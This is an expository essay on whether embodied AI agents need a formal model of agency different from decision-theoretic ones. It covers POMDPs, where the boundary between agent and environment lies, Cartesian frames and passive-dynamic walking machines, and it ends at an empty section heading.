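# Do embodied AI agents need a different formal model of agency from decision-theoretic agents?

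## The decision-theoretic agent and what embodiment adds

In decision theory, and in most of artificial intelligence, an agent is a rule for choosing actions. The rule receives information about the world, selects the action with the best expected result, and passes it to an environment, which returns new information. Economists apply this model to consumers and firms. Researchers also apply it to game-playing programs and robot controllers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error using a numerical reward.

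An embodied agent senses and acts through a body, physical or simulated, whose properties affect what it can do. The standard model has no separate place for the body, so modellers usually count it as part of the environment. Roboticists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this is a harmless convention or a mistake. Some think the standard model can describe any body if the modeller chooses the variables well. Others have proposed models in which the agent includes its body and sometimes its surroundings.

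### Expected utility

A decision-theoretic agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard, and the expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *x*, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) · U(x)

Suppose a robot arm moves parts from a tray to a conveyor belt. A part placed quickly is worth 10, a part placed slowly 7, and a dropped part −10. A slow swing never drops anything, so its expected utility is 7. A fast swing drops the part one time in five, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and the agent should move slowly. Fitting the arm with rubber pads that halve the drop rate raises the fast swing's expected utility to 8, which makes it the better choice. The agent's utilities and its rule for choosing have not changed, because the body affects only the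 probabilities in this calculation.

The case for describing goals with a single number rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Reinforcement learning makes a similar assumption, the "reward hypothesis", on which every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites a result by Bowling and others that a reward function of the usual kind can capture a set of preferences only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth condition about time. One of the axioms, completeness, requires the agent to rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them, so it excludes goals that involve incomparable values. Another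 axiom excludes some goals that are sensitive to risk. These limits apply to a chess program as much as to a walking robot, so an objection based on embodiment needs other grounds.

### The POMDP, the policy and its value

A robot makes a series of choices, and each one changes the situation for the next. The usual model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. For the robot arm, the POMDP has the following elements.

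- The states *S* are the possible situations, described in enough detail to settle the odds of what happens next: the joint angles and velocities, the position and weight of the part, the friction of the gripper.
- The actions *A* are what the agent can choose, here the voltages it applies to the motors.
- The transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. Gravity, inertia and the behaviour of the motors all go in here.
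- The rewards R(s, a) might be +1 for each part placed, with a small penalty for jerky motion.
- The observations Ω are what the sensors can report, such as camera images and joint readings.
- The observation probabilities O(o | s′, a) give the chance of each report *o* in each state, which allows for blur, noise and a part hidden behind the gripper.

The voltages and rewards come from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook of the field. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the simpler case in which the agent observes the state directly, so the joint readings serve as the state.

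"Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the next state and reward do not depend on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto take this to require that the modeller include in the state whatever in the past makes a difference to the future. For example, a motor that has run all morning is weaker than a cold one, so if heat matters, the modeller adds motor temperature to the state. Much of the model's wide range of application comes from this freedom to enlarge the state, which is a recurring issue in later disputes about bodies.

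Jiao, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems*, count almost all real-life control problems as POMDPs, because different states can produce the same observation. A firmly held part and a slipping one may look identical to the camera. Memory helps, and the textbook way to use it is a belief *b*, a probability for each state, which the agent revises by Bayes' rule after every action and observation:

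b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum runs over the states *s* that the arm might have been in. If the gripper closes and the touch sensor barely registers contact, the agent assigns more probability to "slipping".

A policy, written π, maps what the agent has observed to what it does next. It may give a definite action or a probability for each action. The value of a policy from a given state is the reward it can expect to collect from there onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

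V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

An optimal policy has the highest value available. Choosing one is again expected utility maximisation, where the outcomes are whole courses of events and the utility is discounted reward.

### Where the body goes

Sutton and Barto place the boundary between agent and environment inside the robot's body. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. They write that motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware should therefore usually count as environment, as should an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. For example, an arm's controller can set a voltage at will, but the resulting joint angle also depends on the load, the friction and the previous motion. The arm counts as environment even if the controller has a perfect model of it, since the boundary marks "the limit of the agent's absolute control,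 not of its knowledge". The machinery that computes the reward also counts as external, even if it is inside the robot's casing, because it defines the task.

Another textbook chapter, *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, makes the same division. It describes an agent as controlling only the message it sends to its actuators, which may be noisy, slow or broken. Neither book presents this division as a finding about robots. Sutton and Barto allow different boundaries for different purposes, and Jiao and colleagues call the division into agent, body and environment a modelling choice to assess case by case.

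The mathematics shows what the choice does to the body. Take a run of the robot in which states, observations and actions follow one another, and suppose for simplicity that each state fixes its observation. Jiao and colleagues write the probability of the whole run as a product over time steps:

P(run) = P(s₀) · Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | oₜ)

Each step contributes two factors to the probability of a run, one for the physics, which includes the body, and one for the policy. A common family of learning methods improves the policy by estimating how the expected reward would change with a small change in the policy's adjustable numbers. Taking the logarithm of the probability turns the product of factors into a sum. The physical terms contain none of the adjustable numbers, so their derivatives are zero. The estimate is then an average, over recorded runs, of the rewards multiplied by terms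 that involve only the policy. An engineer can therefore train the arm's controller without writing down the arm's mechanics, by running the arm or a simulation of it and recording what happens.

The body shapes each of those recorded runs, so the learned policy fits that body and perhaps no other. But the procedure never adjusts the body, because all the adjustable numbers are in π. This is convenient for someone who wants a controller for an existing arm, but it doesn't test whether a different arm would need less controlling.

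A body also enters the formalism in a second way. Martin (2022), in *Time to Take Embodiment Seriously*, separates the body's effect on the transition probabilities, through mass and materials, from its effect on the interface, the set of actions and observations that cross the boundary. A heavier gripper changes the transitions, a touch sensor adds observations, and an extra joint adds actions. A modeller can represent all of these effects in the formalism, so the unqualified complaint that decision theory ignores the body is false.

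Even bodily breakdown has a place. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans in an office and knows only whether its battery is high or low. With a low battery it can search, wait or recharge. If it searches, the battery lasts with probability β, and the robot earns the expected number of cans, *r*. Otherwise the battery dies, somebody rescues the robot and recharges it, and the reward is −3. Recharging in time earns nothing and also leads back to a high battery. Comparing the two options, searching beats recharging when

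β · [ r − γ(V(high) − V(low)) ] > 3(1 − β)

With β at 0.9, the bracketed term only has to exceed a third of a can. A perfectly rational robot may therefore run its battery flat from time to time, because the expected reward from collecting cans outweighs the risk of the penalty. The model treats a flat battery as another transition with a penalty, after which the same agent makes the next decision.

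### What the environment cannot do to the agent

The environment in a POMDP need not be passive, contrary to how critics of this picture sometimes describe it. The part on the tray can roll while the arm does nothing, and the transition probabilities cover that just as they cover the results of a push. The environment can also contain other agents. Sutton and Barto note that in a complicated robot, one agent's high-level decisions may form part of the states that a lower-level agent faces.

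Martin makes a more careful version of the complaint, about the body. He argues that everyday reinforcement learning takes an informational view, in which the body is a passive channel that carries sensor readings in and motor commands out. He prefers an instrumental view, in which the body does some of the deciding. His examples include walking machines without motors or sensors whose legs swing into a stable gait, and the notebooks in which people store thoughts for later. He also points to the arrangement of the sensors. Neighbouring pixels in a camera image tend to be related, and designers build networks that exploit this, but the designer has supplied that structure, and the network is less useful on a body whose sensors lack it.

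A POMDP can represent all of these cases. Marks in a notebook are part of the state, writing is an action, and reading produces observations. But the formalism has no way to count the notebook as part of the agent's memory, although it may do the same job as a memory chip inside the casing. Martin argues from examples, many of them animals, in a short workshop paper that contains no new algorithm. He leaves open whether ordinary trial and error, with a suitable reward, would be enough for a robot to exploit its own mechanics. If it would, the instrumental view changes how we describe such a robot but may change little about how we train it.

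The formula for a run places a stricter limit on what the environment can do, because the policy π is the same function at every step. The environment can send π different observations, and a learning algorithm can replace π with a better policy, but no event in the environment can change π itself. The environment can, however, alter or destroy a real controller. Heat can corrupt a chip, an intruder can change the software, and a falling crate can crush the computer along with the arm.

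A modeller can account for destruction by adding a final state in which no action has any effect and no reward arrives. For damage, the modeller can add a variable that records whether the controller is intact, and let the transition probabilities scramble the commands when it is not. The resulting model predicts correctly, but it treats the physical controller as part of the environment. The agent is then only an abstract rule, which still specifies the correct commands after the machine has stopped carrying it out.

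### Embodied and embedded

An agent's controller can be vulnerable even if the agent is not a robot. A program that trades shares has no arms or wheels, but it runs on a server that somebody can unplug, copy or edit, and its own trades might lead somebody to do so. The program is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it models and acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such agents with the "dualistic" agents of traditional theory, which act on their environment from outside and don't need to reason about themselves. Its leading example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, an idealised agent that a later section examines. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* gives the usual formal version of this separation, in which the agent and the environment are two Turing machines (idealised computers) that interact only by exchanging sense data and motor commands.

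The term "embodied" further specifies an agent's equipment. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) define an embodied system as one that is autonomous and in a feedback loop with an environment through sensors and actuators. It has a shape with physical constraints and must cope with delays in perception and movement. They add that body and controller should develop together for the system to be efficient and flexible. Their definition allows for simulated systems.

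Embodiment and embeddedness therefore raise different questions. Claims about embodiment concern how an agent is physically realised, for instance whether its legs are springy or stiff, while claims about embeddedness concern the fact that it is physically realised at all. A real robot is both embodied and embedded, and the trading program is only embedded. A simulated robot is embodied in the simulated world but not embedded there. Falling off a simulated cliff may break its simulated legs, but it does not harm the network that controls the robot, because that network runs outside the simulation. Much research on embodied agents takes place in simulators, and success there shows little about the problems that come from being embedded.

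The terms "embedded" and "embodied" vary in meaning across literatures. The *Introduction* to a Cambridge survey of embodied cognition uses "embedded" for the view that surroundings influence thinking causally, as opposed to views on which they are part of it. Ziemke's *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* distinguishes six notions of embodiment, ranging from any structural coupling between agent and environment to having an organism-like body. *Glamour muscles* (2023) rejects merely having a body as the criterion and instead requires the agent to keep taking part in maintaining and redesigning its body. For comparing formal models, it is enough to use "embodied" in the broad sense of an agent that senses and acts through a body whose properties matter.

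### Three ways a model can succeed or fail

The standard model could be adequate for such agents in three senses. A model passes a test of representation if it can correctly describe how the system behaves under different conditions. It passes a test of explanation if its own terms refer to what produces that behaviour. It passes a test of guidance if designers can use it to build the system or make the system safe.

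The motorless walking machine that Martin mentions shows that a POMDP can represent a system's behaviour without explaining it. The action set has a single member, "do nothing", and the transition probabilities contain the slope, gravity and the swing of the legs. This passes the test of representation, since the modelled machine walks exactly as the real one does. But the model explains nothing here as an account of agency, because the policy, the reward and the maximisation play no part in producing the walk. A boulder rolling down the same slope would get a description of the same form. Mechanics supplies the explanation of the walk. A defender can reply that the transition probabilities contain that explanation, which is true in a sense, but a POMDP can be written just as readily with any other set of probabilities.

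Most cases are less clear-cut. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley, the car succeeds by first reversing to gain momentum. The policy explains why the car reverses, and the car's mass and the valley's shape explain why reversing works. The standard model has a strong record for guidance when the task is to find a controller for a given body. The learning method described above is widely used in robotics, and it works because nobody has to write down the body's mechanics.

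### A standard environment without a standard agent

Abel and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process and relatives such as the POMDP, but no agreed model of an agent. Q-learning, a well-known algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, is not such a model because it is one procedure that an agent might follow rather than a general account of what an agent is. Abel and colleagues call the field's greater attention to environments the "environment spotlight".

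The obvious way to identify a decision-theoretic agent is by its policy, which only pairs observations with actions. The policy doesn't specify how much memory and computation the agent needs to produce those actions, how long that takes, or where in the world it happens. If the same policy runs on a chip inside one robot arm and on a distant server that controls another, the formalism describes the same agent in both cases, even though the arm controlled by the server, a thousand kilometres away, may react too late to catch a falling part.

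Abel and colleagues list embodiment, embedded agency and the boundary between agent and environment among the topics that are hard to study in a general way without a standard model of an agent. Their position paper has no experiment or theorem showing that such a model would settle any of these questions, and they do not choose among several recent proposals for one. They want to keep reinforcement learning, which they regard as a good candidate for a complete science of intelligent agents, but to give agents the same formal attention as environments. If they are right, the proposal to count a robot's body as part of the agent faces a difficulty whatever the facts about robots, because the field has not agreed on the formal object to which the body would be added.

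## Where the agent ends in a thermostat and a robot arm

Every POMDP needs a boundary between agent and environment, and Sutton and Barto let the modeller place it to suit the purpose. This raises the question of whether anything about a machine determines where the agent ends. A household thermostat, the usual small example, has a temperature sensor and a switch that turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It responds to its surroundings and seems to have a goal, but most people hesitate to call it an agent.

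Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on a reference frame, their term for several choices an observer has to make first. Observers who use different frames can reach different conclusions about the same device, so inspecting it more closely can't settle the question. If this is right, even the standard model of an agent that Abel and Harutyunyan called for in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* would not by itself determine which things are agents.

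### Four conditions of agency

Abel and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They divide it into four conditions, adapted from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. To be an agent, a system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal or norm that regulates what it does, and adapt its behaviour in light of that goal. The 2009 definition treats the last two as one condition.

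The thermostat's boundary could enclose only the metal strip that bends as the temperature changes, the whole box on the wall, or both the box and the heater. The output is the closing of an electrical contact if the boundary encloses only the strip, and warm air if it includes the heater. On this view, nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the source of action by contrasting a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. A thermostat falls somewhere between them, because the cooling room closes its switch, which then turns on the heater and warms the room. If a causal model contains only the room, the switch and the heater, control seems to originate in the switch. If the model also includes the occupant who turns the dial, the occupant is a better candidate for the source of control.

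An observer can ascribe a goal to anything that has outputs. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of doing so. A rock fits both the goal of rolling downhill and the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has a mathematically precise version of this problem. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the system does. Researchers therefore add their own principle for choosing among reward functions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more general principle, also supplied by the observer, which is to ascribe goals wherever doing so helps the observer understand the system.

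Whether a system adapts depends on what the observer counts as a change. A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, so it adapts if any change in output counts. But the rule connecting temperature to switch stays the same, so an observer who counts only changes in the rule will call the thermostat fixed. The same is true of a trained policy π, whose actions vary with its inputs under a fixed rule.

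Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of a reference frame and a formal proof as the next step. The missing proof matters because they conclude that any measurement of any system's agency depends on the frame, but their supporting claims are weaker. They hold that boundaries and goals depend on the frame for nearly all systems, and that adaptation does for many. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible models disagree in some cases.

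Some of the disagreement between frames may also be about words. The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule does not change with experience, and any observer can check both facts. Velocity depends on the frame of reference, but physicists have a formula for converting it from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues do not yet have an equivalent for agency.

### Bohr's stick and Otto's notebook

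The boundary can seem movable in people too. The physicist Niels Bohr described someone feeling their way through a dark room with a stick. The stick feels like an object in the hand if they hold it loosely, but if they hold it firmly, the sensation seems to come from the far end, where the stick touches the furniture, so the stick works as part of the person observing. Abel and colleagues use the example to show that an observer could reasonably put the stick on either side of the boundary.

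The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in 1998, arguing in *The Extended Mind* that part of a person's mind can lie outside the head. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook where he writes down everything he needs to know. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga. If a process would count as part of the mind when it happens inside the head, they say, it should also count when it happens outside. They conclude that even before he opened the notebook, Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street. They limit the claim to resources like the notebook, which Otto always carries, can consult easily and trusts, so that his mind doesn't extend to every library. Critics such as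 Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that being connected to a thinking system is not the same as being part of one.

Abel and colleagues cite Clark and Chalmers among those who show that a boundary can go in many places. But Clark and Chalmers place the boundary according to what a thing does, rather than leaving the choice to the observer. By that criterion, the notebook is part of Otto's mind even if a psychologist would find it easier to leave it out, and a tray whose empty slots show which parts a robot arm has already moved would be part of the arm's memory. Their argument supports extending the agent more than it supports treating the boundary as arbitrary.

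### What changes when a processing step moves

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that the choice of boundary affects the central quantities of reinforcement learning. His opening example is a program that learns to play video games from the screen. Programmers usually shrink the image before passing it to a neural network. They can count the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large ones. The program runs identically either way. But Q\*, the function that gives the highest discounted reward available after each action in each state, takes small images as input in the first case and large images in the second, and in general its values differ.

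Jiang uses a small example to show that the theory's guarantees can differ as well. A learner has only one action and meets two situations equally often, with a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. In a robot arm version, the arm always places parts from red trays and always drops parts from blue ones, but a processing step turns the camera image grey before the learner receives it. The learner's only candidate reward function predicts 0.5 every time.

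If the grey-scale step belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, its average reward is 0.5, and the candidate is exactly right. If the step belongs to the agent, there are two situations, and the candidate is wrong by 0.5 in both, for a mean squared error of 0.25. A standard result guarantees that the learned policy earns on average at least

v\* − 2√( C(ε + ε′) )

Here v\* is the best achievable average reward, C measures how well the data cover the available actions (here 1), ε is the error due to limited data (here 0), and ε′ is the squared error of the best candidate. The guarantee is 0.5 if the grey-scale step is outside the agent and 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 if it is inside. The second guarantee is worthless because the reward is never below 0. The learner earns 0.5 on average under either description because it has only one available action.

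Jiang then restates the theory so that the boundary makes no difference. The learning algorithm never uses a state directly. It uses only the numbers that the candidate functions return for the recorded data, and these numbers are the same wherever the modeller draws the line. He therefore lets his assumptions refer to states and actions only through such numbers, averaged over data that the system would naturally produce. The older assumption required some candidate to predict the right reward in every state. His replacement requires a candidate f\* whose average prediction equals the average reward under every policy that the learner might adopt. It must also satisfy

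L(f) − L(f\*) = average of (f − f\*)²

for every candidate f, where L is the mean squared error in predicting the reward. The candidate that always predicts 0.5 meets both requirements, so the guarantee is 0.5 on either side of the boundary.

The equation excludes candidates that are right on average but would be rejected by the algorithm. Suppose the payoff is 0.5 in both situations. Candidate A predicts 1 in one situation and 0 in the other, while candidate B predicts 0.6 in both. A's average prediction is correct, but its mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.01 for B, so an algorithm that minimises squared error selects B.

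Jiang lists the quantities that depend on the boundary, including value functions, the optimal policy and its value, and the Bellman error, a measure of inconsistency between successive value estimates that many algorithms try to reduce. The expected return of a fixed policy from the usual starting situations does not depend on the boundary, since anyone can measure it by running the system many times and taking the average. Jiang's list supports Abel and colleagues' claim of boundary-dependence, but they cite one of his numbered propositions instead, which is about whether finite data can show that a set of candidate functions contains Q\*.

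The optimal policy can depend on how the modeller defines the state. In a simulator, the modeller can define the state as the computer's entire memory, including its random-number generator. Nothing is then random, and the optimal policy is that of an agent that knows every chance event in advance. Jiang constructs a task in which such an agent always succeeds by reacting at the last step to an event that an ordinary learner cannot observe. It doesn't need to do the earlier steps well, so a learner that imitates it may learn nothing useful. An engineer who trains an arm to copy a simulated expert therefore needs to know what the expert could observe.

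Jiang does not recommend abandoning boundary-dependent theory, which makes stronger assumptions and is easier to work with. His revised analysis shows that at least some of this dependence comes from how theorists state their assumptions.

### One arm with two boundaries

Engineers often control a robot arm in layers. An upper layer chooses where the gripper should go next, and a lower layer converts this target pose into torques at the joints. Suppose the upper layer makes 10 decisions a second and the lower layer makes 1,000. A modeller can count only the upper layer as the agent, which makes the lower layer part of the environment along with the joints and links, or count both layers as the agent and put the boundary at the torques.

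Let the model with target poses use a discount factor γ of 0.99, so that a reward loses 1 per cent of its value for every tenth of a second of delay. Each pose step contains 100 torque steps. The factor per torque step, δ, must therefore satisfy δ¹⁰⁰ = 0.99, which makes it about 0.9999. With this conversion, the two models agree about the total. If the reward for pose step *n* is the discounted sum of the rewards *r* within it, then

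Σ γⁿ · [ Σ δʲ · r(100n + j) ] = Σ δᵗ · r(t)

where *j* runs from 0 to 99, because γⁿ = δ¹⁰⁰ⁿ. An engineer who moves the boundary but keeps 0.99 has changed the task. A part placed one second from now would have a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, instead of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The arm would have almost no reason to finish its swing.

Other parts of the model change too. The actions are now torques instead of poses. The settings of the lower layer, such as how stiffly it holds a target, move from the transition probabilities to the policy. A ten-second task involves 10,000 decisions instead of 100, and each one matters less, since a single millisecond of torque hardly affects where the part ends up. This makes it harder for a learner to tell good actions from bad ones. Jiang analyses fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly fits a function to the immediate reward plus the discounted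 value of the next state. His guarantee subtracts the following amount from the return of the policy that f\* recommends:

2/(1 − γ) · [ √(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᵏ · Vmax ]

where *k* is the number of iterations and Vmax the largest possible return. If everything else stays equal, going from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the first term about 10,000 times as large. The number of iterations it takes to bring γᵏ down to 1 per cent rises from about 460 to about 46,000.

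The best achievable return may also rise but cannot fall, because an agent that sets torques can do whatever the pose-setting agent does by imitating the lower layer, provided it has the same sensor readings and memory. It can also do things the lower layer does not allow, such as relaxing the joints when the gripper touches the conveyor belt.

Redrawing the boundary between agent and environment changes what the theory calls optimal, but it doesn't change what a finished arm does. If both layers keep running the same code, the motors receive the same currents, and the arm drops the same number of parts and hits a person in its way with the same force. Changing what a learner may adjust, however, will usually produce a different machine. Sutton and Barto's rule, which puts the boundary at the limit of what the agent can change at will, is most useful when an engineer is deciding what the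 learner may adjust. If the manufacturer has sealed the lower layer, it is part of the environment for an engineer who can train only the upper one.

### An experimental test for agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a way to find out which parts of a system make decisions. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit meets the definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

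Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse steps left or right and slips to the opposite side one time in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it steps right and 0.3 if it steps left, so it steps right. The experimenter then changes the conditions and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. The mouse steps left if the cheese is now usually on the left, or if the cheese stays on the right but the ice now usually carries the mouse to the opposite side. The step counts as a decision because the mouse changes it when the effects of its actions change. In another experiment, the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only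 as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such interventions correctly identifies decisions, goals and the agents they belong to. The proof assumes, among other things, that every agent chooses optimally in all circumstances, which real animals and robots don't do.

A thermostat on its own fails the test because, if somebody modified the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Designers who knew about the modification would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but that a trained policy is generally not one once it stops learning. A robot arm that runs fixed code in both layers would then fail the test wherever the modeller drew the boundary,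 but the arm together with a process that would retrain it could pass. In the standard model, by contrast, the agent is just the fixed policy.

The outcome depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model omits the real goal but includes a variable that leads to it, the procedure labels that variable as the goal. For the thermostat and its designers, the goal would be room temperature if the model had no variable for the occupants' comfort. Abel and colleagues base their claim about the source of action on this kind of dependence. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, though, the heater experiment has a definite result that the modeller cannot change.

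When a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure merges them into a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to correct in later work, although someone persuaded by the example of Otto's notebook might be less sure that it is one.

A badly drawn boundary can also mislead a safety analysis. Some learning systems consist of a critic, whose goal is to predict the reward for each action accurately, and an actor, whose goal is to select the action with the highest predicted reward. If a modeller counts only the critic as an agent, a standard incentive analysis leads to the wrong conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, so the analysis does not apply, because it is valid only for one. A coarser model that treats the actor and critic as one agent gives the right answer.

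### Moving the gripper into the agent

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives rules for moving a piece of the world across the boundary between agent and environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives an outcome for each pair. It can be written as a table, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

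Suppose a robot arm's controller chooses a fast or a slow swing, the gripper holds the part firmly or loosely, and the part is light or heavy. If the gripper counts as part of the environment, the decision table has two rows, one for each swing, and four columns, one for each combination of grip and weight.

| | Firm, light | Firm, heavy | Loose, light | Loose, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | placed quickly | dropped | dropped | dropped |
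| **Slow** | placed slowly | placed slowly | placed slowly | dropped |

With the gripper in the agent, the choice of grip moves to the rows.

| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm and fast** | placed quickly | dropped |
| **Firm and slow** | placed slowly | placed slowly |
| **Loose and fast** | dropped | dropped |
| **Loose and slow** | placed slowly | dropped |

Both tables contain the same eight combinations with the same outcomes, but the agents differ in what they can bring about. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the 2020 post that presented the idea, counts an event as controllable if the agent has one option that guarantees it and another that rules it out. In the first table, neither row guarantees that the arm places the part, and neither guarantees a drop. In the second table, a firm grip with a slow swing always places the part, and a loose grip with a fast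 swing always drops it, so the agent controls whether the arm places the part.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the first agent a multiplicative subagent of the second, meaning that it relates to the second as a player does to a team. Their general operation for moving something into the agent would give the second table four columns, because it allows the weight of the part to depend on the grip. Here the weight does not depend on the grip, and the extra columns would not change what the agent can guarantee.

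Counting the gripper as part of the agent adds to the agent's actions but also removes one of its possible observations. In this framework, an agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of taking one when the fact is true and the other when it is false. A controller with a touch sensor could observe the grip, provided the outcomes also record the grip. Once the gripper is part of the agent, the agent controls the grip, and Garrabrant proves that no agent can observe what it controls. An observable fact has to be true throughout a column or false throughout it, since otherwise the agent would have an option that made the fact false whenever it was true, which is a contradiction. A controllable fact is true throughout one row and false throughout another, and every column crosses both rows, so it can't be observable.

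Cartesian frames contain no probabilities, so nobody could use the tables above to calculate whether a fast swing is worth the risk. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and a full treatment of utility to later work. The framework also assumes that the agent can freely choose any row, and whether the arm can do so is a factual question. If the gripper is a spring that the controller cannot adjust, the second table is false, because nothing in the machine can select a firm grip.

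### What follows if the boundary is a choice

The standard model of agency can represent a robot correctly even if nothing in the world determines where the boundary between agent and environment goes. With the discount converted, both models of the arm predict the same motion and the same return for the machine as built. This answers a possible argument for a new model of agency for robots, that the standard model requires a boundary and therefore describes the modeller's conventions instead of the robot. The boundary does matter for claims such as "this arm behaves optimally", which are incomplete until someone specifies what the agent can observe and do. Modellers can already specify both in the standard formalism, through its sets of actions and observations.

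The same argument would count against putting the body inside the agent, because if no boundary is better than any other, one that includes the gripper is no better than one that leaves it out. People who think the body really belongs to the agent need a reason, and they have proposed several besides Clark and Chalmers's functional criterion, including boundaries found by statistical independence and goals that arise from a body's need to keep itself working. Any of these can succeed only if observers are less free to choose the boundary than Abel and colleagues suggest.

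The choice of boundary is less free than the word "arbitrary" implies. A boundary can misdescribe the machine, like the one that gives the controller command over a spring. It can also be accurate but unsuitable, as when a learner has to make 10,000 decisions where 100 would do. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible standard. The standard model also has no general rule for choosing a boundary, though an engineer can use it to work out the consequences of placing one at the torques or at the target poses.

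Redrawing the boundary also explains nothing about the body. In both tables, a firm grip holds the part by the same friction. To find out how much a body contributes to a behaviour, researchers have to change the body and see how much control the new one needs.

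## Walking machines that need little or no control

Engineers can build a body that performs one task without a controller. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes two-legged machines that settle into a steady walk down a shallow slope, powered only by gravity. These passive-dynamic walkers don't measure the position of a leg or compute when to swing it. They are the extreme case for including the body in a model of agency, because the body and the slope produce the whole walk and leave no choices for an agent to make.

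### How a machine walks downhill by itself

McGeer starts with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim and rolls on the ends of its spokes. Whenever a new spoke hits the ground, the wheel loses a fixed fraction of its kinetic energy, so on level ground it soon stops. On a slope it also gains a fixed amount of energy between impacts, because it drops by the same height each time. Let *E* be the kinetic energy just after an impact, *G* the gain from the slope and *c* the fraction that survives an impact. Then

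E(next) = c · (E + G)

The energy stays constant at E\* = cG/(1 − c), and any deviation from E\* is multiplied by *c* at every step. A wheel that rolls too fast slows down because it loses more energy at each impact than the slope restores, while one that rolls too slowly loses less and speeds up, as long as it has enough energy to get over the next spoke. The wheel therefore regulates its speed without any part of it comparing that speed with a target. McGeer's formula gives a *c* of about 0.74 for a wheel comparable to his walking machine, so a wheel with 20 per cent too much energy has 15 per cent too much after one step and about 4 per cent after five.

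McGeer's walking machine has two stiff legs with curved feet, joined at the hip. One leg rolls over its foot while the other swings forward like a pendulum. The legs' length and mass distribution determine how long the swing takes, and with suitable proportions the free foot lands in time to stop the machine from falling. On a slope of 2.5 per cent, the machine walked at 0.46 metres per second. McGeer calculated that an error in its speed shrinks to 70 per cent with each step. A mismatch between stride length and speed shrinks to 83 per cent and changes sign, so a long step follows a short one.

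This stability has narrow limits. McGeer started the machine by hand and found that many walkers of this kind tolerate an error of only a few per cent in the starting speed of the supporting leg. If someone stands the machine upright and lets go, it falls over. A little friction in the hip can make the gait impossible. The stiff legs also needed small motors to lift the feet clear of the ground. These motors wasted about 3 joules per step, compared with about 0.2 joules for the walking itself. McGeer calculated that passive knees could replace the motors. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) later built a walker with knees and swinging arms, 85 centimetres tall, that walked down a slope of 3.1 degrees at about half a metre per second.

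### Replacing the slope with small motors

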